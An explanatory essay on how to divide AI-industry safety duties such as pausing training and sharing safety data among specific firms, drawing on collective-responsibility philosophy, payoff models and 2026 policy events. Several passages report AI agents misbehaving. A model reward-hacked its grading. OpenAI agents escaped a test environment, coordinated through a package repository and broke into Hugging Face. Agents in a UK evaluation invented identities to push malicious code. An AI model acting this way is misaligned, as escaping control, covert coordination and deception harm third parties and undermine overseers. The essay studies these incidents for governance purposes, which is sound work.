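# Assigning industry-wide AI safety obligations to the firms able to meet them

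## What is being asked of the AI industry, and which actors could do it

An industry-wide obligation is a demand addressed to all developers of artificial intelligence together, such as a call to slow down or to share what they know about dangers, that doesn't specify which of them must do what. Such demands bear mostly on the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of these companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number in the United States at five to ten. Other firms build products on the models or supply the computing power, and public bodies and outside experts test the results.

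An industry has no chief executive or data centres of its own, so only particular firms and public bodies can carry out an industry-wide obligation. Assigning one therefore means identifying its duty-bearers, the firms or bodies that have to perform each specific act. "AI companies should slow down" has to be restated as specific acts before it can be assigned, such as "Firm A will start no training run above a stated size before 1 March".

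On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement on the prospect that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. They wrote that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, yet each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

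akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, in a saved copy also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The number later reached 1,386. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the request gives their companies no task. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the option of one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

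*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports what the heads of the companies themselves said six weeks later, on 12 September. That morning Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the developer SpaceXAI, answered "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Berkowitz left open whether the four meant the same thing by "slow". David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their words were a bid for regulation that would favour them.

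So the employees turned to Washington, which got voluntary promises from the companies. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the dated commitments Stan lists is a commitment to slow down. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, made the same commitments as OpenAI, although the two companies control very different things.

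### Two demands and the acts inside them

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a stated activity. People who call for one could mean any of at least three activities.

One proposed restriction is on training large new models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, considers a version in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, and monitoring mechanisms in the hardware verify that nobody uses chips for a prohibited run. Such a ban would not restrict models that already exist.

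The US government has already made developers stop releases, which is different from stopping training. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both measures restricted access to finished models, and a developer under such an order can keep training the next one.

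A developer can also stop using a new model to build its successor. This step is the closest to what worried the signatories in July and the hardest to observe, because the work happens inside the company before any release. A ban on release could even speed up that work by freeing computing power from serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, offered American regulators several options, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes. One is to make a company wait, nine months in the example, before using a new model for AI research. Another, nearly the reverse of a ban on release, is to pause capability improvements and devote all computing power to serving customers.

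The companies' own safety policies also differ on what stopping means, so two firms could each keep a promise to "stop" and do different things. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches the danger level that the company calls Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Another policy that the paper examines calls for withholding deployment when the risk is unacceptable, and has no provision for a model already running.

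A single firm can also stop on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI had to pause its own training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* records two earlier cases at Anthropic. In February 2026, the company rolled back part of a model's training after finding reward hacking, meaning the model earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. In April, it froze some of its training environments. Anthropic disclosed both only in August, so outsiders could not have credited the company with either delay at the time or matched it.

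The other demand is that companies share safety data: incident reports, test results, known weaknesses, and records of how they trained and monitored a model. Here too, "share" can mean different things, depending mainly on who receives the information and who selects it.

- **Reporting incidents.** The developer tells a public authority what went wrong. Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act already requires this of the providers of the most capable models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Much then depends on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to an American law of 2022 on cyber incidents: four years on, there is still no settled definition of the events that firms must report under it.
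- **Exchanging test results.** The recipients are rivals, or a body that rivals set up. In September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
- **Admitting outside evaluators.** Experts from another organisation work inside the company and see things that nobody there chose to send them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan: offices, access badges and company laptops.

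### The actors and what each controls

Once the demands are in pieces, it becomes possible to ask who could perform each piece.

| Actor | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Their own training runs, internal use of new models, release dates, and the records of all this |
| Firms that adapt or deploy models | Which model goes into their product, what it may do there, and what they report when it fails |
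| Cloud firms and chipmakers | The supply of computing power, and some knowledge of who uses how much |
| Regulators | Binding orders, reporting duties and penalties, within their own borders |
| Government test institutes | Official tests of dangerous capabilities, where they have access to the model |
| Independent evaluators | Their own tests and findings, as far as a developer lets them in |
| Industry associations | Common standards and channels of exchange for their members |

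Only the developers in the first row can carry out a pause directly. Cloud firms and chipmakers can make a pause easier to verify or harder to evade. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reporting on how data centres use their capacity and a ban on exporting advanced chips to states without certified regulation. A hospital that uses a chatbot has no control over training runs, but it may be the first to see a failure.

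The testers have less power than their titles suggest. Under one proposed American framework, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that this is part of a general pattern in which the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different actors, with no structure connecting them. Companies build models and decide whether to release them, while independent evaluators can only inspect them and warn of problems. Governments can regulate, but AI competition crosses their borders.

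The table also has a gap because, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, each developer can slow only itself.

### Why a willing firm may still not act

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described the difficulty early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Careful development takes money and time. If the first firm to market gains a lasting advantage, each firm has a reason to take less care than it would like the whole field to take. This is a collective action problem, in which each party sensibly follows its own interest and all end up with a result that none of them wanted.

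The table illustrates this with two firms, each of which either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's. Only the order of the numbers matters, with 4 the best outcome for a firm and 1 the worst.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B holds back, firm A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Countries can face the same dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two governments as the players, which matters because a pact among American firms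 would leave Chinese ones free to race.

Whether the numbers really stand in this order is a matter of dispute. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. Let *q* be the probability of that, *W* the gain from winning safely and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and count mutual restraint as zero. A firm that races alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That falls below zero, so that holding back together becomes the better choice, once

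$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a risk of 10 percent. Above it, the 3 and the 4 in the table swap, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm prefers to hold back if the other does. If the other races, racing is still better, because in this model the danger is the same whoever wins and racing at least gives a firm a chance of winning. Firms that sincerely fear the technology can therefore keep racing because they lack assurance that the others will hold back, which fits the public statements of 2026 fairly well.

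*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms care only about profit, which addresses the doubt that a company would weigh a catastrophe so heavily when its owners can lose no more than the company. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the risk is low, only racing can last. At middling risk, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, and at high risk, pacing can last but unrestrained racing cannot. Estimates of the real risk differ so much, even among the heads of the companies, that nobody can say with confidence which case applies.

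Fudenberg and Koh also link the two demands. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Slowing down therefore depends partly on sharing information. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. In the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, though convincing them is hard.

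Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is more likely when a firm loses less by holding back alone (the 1), when it gains less by racing against a cautious rival (the 4), when joint restraint is worth more (the 3) and when a joint race is worse for everyone (the 2). The fifth factor is trust, which determines what each firm expects the other to do. A practical way to test a proposed assignment is to ask which of these factors it would change, and for which firms.

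Some safety measures put a developer at little competitive disadvantage if it acts alone. A developer that publishes who in the company has the power to stop a training run gives away no technical secret and loses little time. Rosenbacke and colleagues think any laboratory could do this alone within a week. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The argument that nobody can move first is a much stronger excuse for not halting training for a long period than for not reporting incidents.

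### From a demand to an assignment

Assigning either demand to specific actors takes a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. Someone has to choose a principle for dividing the burden, such as who created the danger or who can best reduce it. After using the principle to identify candidates, they have to judge whether each one has the control, knowledge, resources and legal freedom to do what the assignment requires. Lawmakers then need a measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power or yearly revenue, so that a firm can tell whether a duty covers it.

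With that settled, the acts involved in a pause and in data sharing can be assigned to particular firms. Both may require rivals to agree, so antitrust law has to be considered before anyone signs. Tasks that rivals cannot credibly do for themselves, such as checking their own compliance, fall to regulators, evaluators and industry bodies. Somebody must also pay for the safety work and for any damage that the firm at fault cannot cover. The last decision is how much a firm is still obliged to do when it has done its part and the other has not, as in the lower-left and upper-right cells of the payoff table.

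## Choosing a principle for dividing a shared duty

A duty normally belongs to someone who can act on it, and an industry cannot act. Philosophers have argued since at least 1970 about whether an unorganised group can still owe something as a group, and the answer affects what a single AI company owes. If the frontier developers share a duty, each has to account for its part; otherwise, a company that has broken no rule can fairly ask why a demand addressed to "the labs" concerns it.

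### Whether rival firms can owe anything together

Virginia Held opened the debate with *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, retells its best-known case with a small change. A few strangers sit in a subway car while a bully beats up a defenceless passenger. The bully is stronger than any one of them, so anyone who stepped in alone would get hurt, but two together could stop him, and nobody does anything. Held argued that we would hold this random collection of strangers "morally responsible for its failure to act as a group", although it has no leader and no way of making decisions. She added that every member then shares the responsibility, perhaps in very different proportions.

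Her claim holds only if the action needed is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome is clearly good, as quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021). Held also thought that members of an unorganised group can sometimes be responsible for failing to organise, even when none of them is responsible for the action that an organised group should have taken. It is close to obvious, in Held's sense, that an AI developer should warn others when its model breaks into their systems. The case for a pause is not obvious, since even people who want the option to pause disagree about whether to use it. On Held's terms, then, the firms might be at fault for having no way to decide together on a pause, but hardly for not pausing.

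Her critics answer that only agents can have duties, and that strangers in a subway car are not an agent. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, calls the first claim the agency principle and pairs it with a capacity principle, the rule that "ought" implies "can". Together, the two principles imply that nobody had a duty to stop the beating, which is hard to believe. No single passenger had a duty to overpower the bully because none could do it alone, and the passengers as a group had no duty because they weren't an agent.

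Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, accepts both principles and proposes a duty that an individual could perform, which is to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once such a group exists, it is an agent and acquires the larger duty itself. In the case of AI, each developer would have a duty to make a real effort to set up a body with the authority to decide, and that body would then have the larger duty. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026 might be a start.

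Schwenkenbecher objects to any version of the founders' duty that also requires them to make sure the new body does its job, because no single member controls its decisions once it exists. A company with one vote in six cannot guarantee how a standards body will rule. It can be answerable only for having helped to create the body and for how it votes.

Schwenkenbecher also thinks that people often don't need to form a new agent. Suppose five passers-by come upon a car crash. Two of them secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and the other two pull the driver out and give first aid. They have no constitution, and none of them could have saved the driver alone. In her view they hold the duty jointly, much as two people perform a dance that neither could perform alone. Each must contribute until she has reason to believe that the goal has been reached or that others whose help is necessary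 will not help.

That last condition leaves a loophole, because people can release one another from the duty by all announcing that they won't help. To close it, Schwenkenbecher requires each person to try, within reasonable limits, to persuade the others. Each must also offer more than "I will if you will", because promises of that form can leave everyone waiting for someone else to begin. She adopts Robert Goodin's proposal that each person also promise to act if the others have made that conditional promise. Suppose three AI companies each promise to pause if the other two pause. None of them is yet committed to pausing. If each also promises to pause if the other two have made that first promise, the conditions are met once all three have made both promises.

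In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe rejects the agency principle itself. He separates the group that bears a duty from the people who have to respond to it. For example, small children in a theatre ought to be quiet, but their parents have to see to it. In his more serious example, the German people in 1945 perhaps had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally accountable. No individual German could do that, but individuals could help build a state with courts that could. Schwenkenbecher replies that nobody can have a duty that someone else do something, and that Wringe has confused the group's duty with its members' duties. In *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), Wringe answers that the two are distinct, but that the group's duty explains why the members have theirs.

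The same article gives a rule that fits the AI case. When a group has a grave duty that its members are unlikely to fulfil spontaneously, each member must do what it can to promote forms of organisation that would let the group fulfil it. Wringe counts a duty as grave enough if neglecting it would violate the basic rights of many people. Unlike Collins, he allows for several organisations where one would do the job badly. For AI, a reporting channel, a testing institute and a forum for agreeing on a pause could be separate bodies.

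Wringe also thinks that each member keeps some duty to do its part, though other considerations can outweigh it. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, sees no point in such a duty when the others will certainly do nothing. A tow-truck driver, for example, need not hitch up a car if the company's owner has provided nowhere to tow it. Aas instead requires members to be ready to act. He imagines the bodyguard of the murderous Roman emperor Caligula, whose members could remove him together but cannot safely ask one another about it. A guard who would join in once he was sure enough of the others has done all he owes, while one who would falter is at fault even if no attempt takes place. For Aas, the group has a duty when every member ought to be ready in this way and general readiness would probably lead to action. Readiness includes removing whatever stops people from signalling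 it.

Outsiders can inspect much of a company's readiness, unlike a guard's intentions. A firm that would pause if its rivals did should be able to name the person who can stop a training run and say what evidence would convince it that the others had stopped. A firm that says it is willing to pause but has prepared none of this is not ready in Aas's sense.

Another thought experiment, which Schmid reports from Sara Rachel Chant, comes closest to a race. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child would live if each gave up a last sip of water, but nobody can safely lower a gun first. Chant concludes that the three are to blame together but not individually. Schmid suggests an intuitive explanation, which is that they chose to threaten one another instead of helping the child. AI companies that plead competitive pressure are in a similar position,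 because the pressure on each firm is real but comes from what the firms are doing.

The AI industry fits these arguments better than most groups do. Each company is already an agent, with a board and a budget, and Schwenkenbecher counts business corporations among the groups that can bear duties of their own. The companies also communicate already. Their heads answer one another in public within hours, and six companies have signed the same White House accord. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports Stanley Bates's objection that the groups in Held's examples already discuss what to do, and so have an informal way of deciding. This counts against Held's claim about truly random collections, but not against applying Held's argument to companies that are already in contact.

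The size of the group also matters. Schwenkenbecher denies that all of humanity can hold a joint duty to limit climate change, because so many people cannot form a common goal or know what the others will do. A group of five to ten American developers is much more like the passers-by at the crash. Chinese developers are harder to include because they and the American firms have fewer ways to assure one another that they will do their part. Schwenkenbecher's later article, *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, proposes starting from what a group's members know when working out what they owe together. If she is right, a developer that has alarming test results has less excuse for inaction than one that has never seen such results.

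So there are good grounds for saying that the frontier developers have a joint duty at least to create a means of acting together and to be ready to use it. How much each of them owes is a separate question, which Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, treats as a problem of distributive justice. Schwenkenbecher discusses it only briefly. She writes that those best placed to start joint action have the strictest duty to start it, and that each member's capacity helps determine its burden.

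### Cause, benefit, ability and role

The usual formulation of the problem comes from Miller (2001), *Distributing Responsibilities*, which defines remedial responsibility for a bad situation as a special obligation to put it right, one that the rest of the world does not share equally. Miller considered which connections to the situation could give someone this obligation, such as having caused the harm, being to blame for it, being able to help, or belonging to the same community as the victims. Other philosophers add having profited from the harm. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, list promises, harm, benefits from injustice and other people's need among the familiar sources of individual obligation, and ask how each applies to an organised group.

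The rule that whoever creates a danger should deal with it has the widest appeal. It also improves incentives, because a developer that pays in proportion to the risk it creates has a reason to create less. But the cause of a harm can be hard to identify. When an AI agent does damage, one company may have trained the model, another may have given it access to a network, and a third person may have set it the task, while competitors' haste may have shortened the testing. Identifying the cause is even harder when the harm results from a failure to prevent it. Petersson imagines someone trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If nobody lifts it, every pair of people in the world is equally involved causally. We blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't, so we are assigning blame by knowledge and ability rather than by causation.

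Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts on other grounds that contributors to a collective harm must always cover its costs between them. A defender of the causal rule can concede part of this by not claiming that contributors are guilty. Strict liability makes people pay for damage even when they were not at fault, and Petersson points out that its purpose is to compensate for harm and prevent it, regardless of what people deserve. A levy on large training runs could have the same purpose.

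Another principle assigns the duty to those who profit. A company that keeps the gains from a dangerous activity while strangers bear the danger treats them unfairly, and those gains could pay for their protection. But philosophers usually tie this duty to benefits from injustice, and selling a useful product is not in itself unjust. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the company earns its money by imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. The principle is also hard to apply because many others gain. Customers benefit from AI, and a chipmaker may profit from a training run on which the developer loses money. The principle would also exempt a laboratory that has a dangerous model but no product to sell.

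People in danger need help to arrive above all, which favours giving the task to whoever is able to do it, since assigning it to a firm that cannot do it protects nobody. However, this principle ignores how firms became able or unable. A firm that has put all its money into its next training run has nothing left for safety, so a more careful competitor with reserves has to pay. "Able" can also mean either good at the task or able to afford it, and these may be true of different firms. A small laboratory might have the best researchers on deceptive models and very little money.

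Roles and agreements are the least disputed grounds for assigning a duty. A regulator accepted its task along with its powers, and a company that signed a pledge has little ground to object when others hold it to that pledge. But companies choose what to sign. They can leave out whatever they would find most burdensome, as the dated commitments under the White House accord leave out any slowdown, and a company that signs nothing has no duty on this basis. If promises were the only source of duties, the most cooperative firms would end up with most of them.

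Under Miller's own solution, which he called a connection theory, any one of the links can be enough to make someone responsible. When different links connect different people to the same harm, we have to compare the strength of those links. The practical advantage is that there is nearly always somebody to act. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state that was to blame for causing deprivation elsewhere might owe no remedy under the theory. Brooks adds that no international mechanism exists to make the responsible states provide help. Both objections apply to AI companies with little change.

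### A billion dollars and four firms

Suppose four firms must fund a safety task costing 1 billion dollars, such as a shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities. Firm A has 40 percent of their combined computing power, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. Their shares of revenue, in the same order, are 50, 35, 5 and 10 percent, and their shares of spare cash are 10, 0, 70 and 20 percent. Computing power can serve as a rough measure of how much each firm contributes to the problem, revenue of how much it benefits, and spare cash of how much it is able to pay. Each percentage point of a firm's share then costs it 10 million dollars.

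| Bill in millions of dollars | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By computing power | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| By revenue | 500 | 350 | 50 | 100 |
| By spare cash | 100 | 0 | 700 | 200 |
| Equal mix of all three | 333 | 217 | 317 | 133 |
| By computing power, up to each firm's cash | 200 | 0 | 533 | 267 |

Firm C pays fourteen times as much under the ability rule as under the benefit rule. Firm B has nearly a third of the computing power but pays nothing if shares are based on spare cash, which illustrates Brooks's objection. B also earns 35 percent of the revenue, so it has presumably chosen to spend what it earns, and under a spare-cash rule it could keep paying nothing by continuing to do so.

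The firms are unlikely to settle this by voting. If they had to choose between dividing the duty by revenue and dividing it by spare cash, A and B would vote for cash, while C and D would vote for revenue. Each side could cite a respectable principle that also saves it money.

A mixed rule looks like the natural compromise. If *c*, *r* and *s* are a firm's shares of computing power, revenue and spare cash, *T* is the cost of the task, and the three weights *w* add up to one, the firm pays

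$$\text{bill} = T\,(w_c\,c + w_r\,r + w_s\,s)$$

The fourth row of the table weights the three principles equally. Every firm does better than under its worst single principle, but B owes 217 million dollars that it doesn't have to spare. The weights are also hard to defend. If computing power and revenue count equally, A pays the most when the weight on spare cash is below about 35 percent, and C pays the most when it is above that. Equal weighting puts it at 33 percent, so a small and rather arbitrary adjustment changes who pays the most, and neither Miller's theory nor its rivals are precise enough to settle which weights are right.

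Another way to combine principles is to use each for a different purpose. In the last row, computing power determines each firm's share and available cash sets a ceiling, assuming the four firms have 2 billion dollars of spare cash between them. A owes 400 million but has only 200 million, and B owes 300 million but has nothing. C and D cover the missing 500 million in proportion to their own computing power. The task is fully funded, but D, the smallest user of computing power, pays more than under any of the three single principles. It would be fairer to treat the extra payments by C and D as loans, which A and B repay when they can. A and B would then still pay for the risk they created, and the work wouldn't have to wait until they had the money.

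All of this works because firms can transfer money to one another. C can pay for testing that D's researchers carry out, so who pays can be decided separately from who acts. But only A can halt its own training, no matter how much money C has, so any division of actions must take into account what each firm controls.

### What experts say, and assignment by control

Control also features prominently in the largest survey of opinion on the matter, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 specialists judged how severe each of 24 kinds of AI risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was most responsible for addressing it. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own.

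Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility in three parts: capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should), and causal influence (whose failure to act would allow the harm). Causal influence is broader than Miller's idea of cause because it includes people who could prevent a harm they did not help create.

The specialists gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, including governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, because those most responsible for reducing the risks would not suffer most from them. Racing between developers or states was one of the 24 risks. On average, the specialists gave a 16.6 percent chance that racing would lead to catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried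 on as before. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

The survey result is good evidence of whom informed people expect to act, but weaker support for any one principle, because the definition combines several. Two specialists could give developers the same rating, one because they think the obligation belongs to developers and the other because they think nobody else is able to act. The categories are also broad. "General-purpose AI developers" covers all four firms in the example above, so the survey helps identify candidates but doesn't show how to divide the duty among them.

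In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) offer a more exact method, borrowed from criminology. In routine activity theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions of the theory describe three positions from which someone can prevent a crime. Handlers control the offender, guardians protect the target, and place managers run the setting. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or escaped restrictions, and they assign prevention to the organisations that hold such positions, including developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms. They separate this assignment from blame and legal liability, so an organisation can be given a task before anything has gone wrong and without proof of fault.

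The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the method widens the list. About 1,200 agents from an internal OpenAI model used a package repository, an online store of software components, as a message board. Some 700 of them took part in the attack, with the help of publicly exposed login credentials. OpenAI was the handler, since it had trained the agents and built the environment they escaped from. The repository's operator was the manager of the place where they exchanged messages, and Hugging Face was the guardian of its own systems. A search for the cause might well have stopped at OpenAI. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly criticise the word "misalignment" because it keeps attention on the developer and hides the registries, platforms and victims whose defences also failed.

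Sometimes a public body holds the most important position because it decides what the models can access. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during an evaluation. The agents, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, they invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, and the attempt did no harm only because the maintainer refused.

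If duties go to whoever has control, both pausing and sharing safety data fall first to the developers, since each controls its own training runs and, at first, the records of them. The rule would be unfair if it also decided who pays. The maintainer who refused the malicious code had control but had neither created the danger nor earned anything from it, and it would be hard to justify making such people guard the internet against other people's AI agents at their own expense. It makes more sense to assign actions to those with control and divide the costs mainly by who caused the danger and who benefits from it, without requiring a firm to pay more at once than it can afford. Agreements can then settle the details.

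The evidence for the method is still thin. The 18 incidents include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed, and Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the criminological theories plausibly fit them. Nobody has yet shown that assigning prevention this way reduces incidents. A developer can also give up control by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because it can no longer withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it. If duties depended only on present control, publication would end most of the developer's responsibility just when the risk became hardest to contain. The rule therefore has to count the control a firm had when it decided to publish.

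## Testing whether a given firm is able to perform

A company assigned a task under any of these principles may reply that it can't perform it. If that is true, most moral philosophers accept the reply as a full answer because "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. A doctor on a plane ought to help a passenger who collapses, but she has no duty to operate on his heart without instruments. Being able to do something does not, however, create a duty to do it by itself.

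A common definition is that people can do something if they would succeed after trying in earnest. A company tries when those who run it give the necessary orders and pay for them to be carried out. Suppose a chief executive says that her board would never let her halt a training run. She may be unable to halt it herself, but the board is part of the company, so if it could order the halt and refuses, the company is unwilling rather than unable. The same is true if shareholders vote a halt down. A court order forbidding the halt does make the company unable, because it binds the company whatever anyone inside decides.

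Unwillingness does not excuse a firm, since a duty that lapsed whenever someone disliked it would not be a duty. Cost does not make a firm unable to perform either. A firm that would lose a month's revenue by stopping a dangerous training run can still stop it. But cost can make a demand unreasonable, depending on what is at stake. A loss large enough to excuse a firm from fixing a minor fault would not excuse it from preventing mass deaths.

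People can also make themselves unable to meet an obligation. Suppose a man has to repay a friend on Friday but gambles the money away on Thursday. Philosophers disagree about whether he still has a duty to pay on Friday or has only broken an earlier duty to keep the money safe, but he is at fault either way. He also should still do whatever he can, such as warning his friend and paying later. A developer that signs away its power to stop, or never hires anyone to look for danger, is in much the same position. Its excuse is better if it could not have foreseen that it would need the ability it gave up.

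Because each developer in the AI race can slow only itself, none has a duty to slow the whole industry. Competition may make it expensive and perhaps pointless for a developer to halt its own training run, but the developer is still able to do so.

### Six questions for any firm and any act

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based body with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and several Western institutions, recommends dividing responsibilities by three things. They are each actor's actual control over models and their uses, its access to information, and its capacity to respond. For a company, capacity to respond covers several different things, which are easier to check separately. The test then has six questions:

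1. Does the firm control the activity?
2. Does it have the information it needs to know when to act?
3. Does it have the staff and computing power?
4. Can it afford the act?
5. Can its leaders bind it, given its board, its investors and any stock market listing?
6. Is it legally free to act?

If any answer is "no", the firm is unable to perform the act at that moment. The next question is whether the firm itself caused that inability.

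A developer controls a training run it carries out on machines it owns or rents. It controls a released model as long as customers can reach the model only through servers the developer can shut off. It has much less control over what customers build with the model.

Firms often lack information about the risks they need to address. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that nine had made no commitment to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. A firm that doesn't look for a danger can truthfully say it didn't know about it, even though it could have looked.

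Finding out what went wrong in a training run takes many more people than stopping it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI (now SpaceXAI). Any company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for such a team, so understaffing at this level is nearly always the company's own doing.

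Anthropic's finances show how the fourth question depends on how long the act lasts. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had $131 billion on hand, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. It could very probably afford to halt training for a few weeks, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, because the commitments are about six times the cash and the company would presumably still owe the money while its models fell behind. But Anthropic chose to sign those contracts. A developer that expects to face a pause can try to negotiate the right to postpone deliveries, and if it never tries, it is partly responsible for its later shortage of money.

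The fifth question covers both stopping today and promising to stop later. Anthropic's leaders look unusually free to stop today. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, and says founders and employees together can overrule the trust set up to guard Anthropic's mission. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' interests with "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It has also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Shareholders who buy after such a warning will find it harder to claim that a costly safety measure surprised them. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic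 won't slow down alone, even though its leaders have the power to do so.

Promising to stop later is harder, because leaders can usually rewrite the policies they adopt. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* examines five things that might hold a developer to a pause: management's own scaling policy, customers, the partners who finance its computing power, public shareholders, and a trust created for the purpose. It argues that none of them is now set up to do this. If that is right, outsiders cannot count on the founders to halt training, even though the founders are able to.

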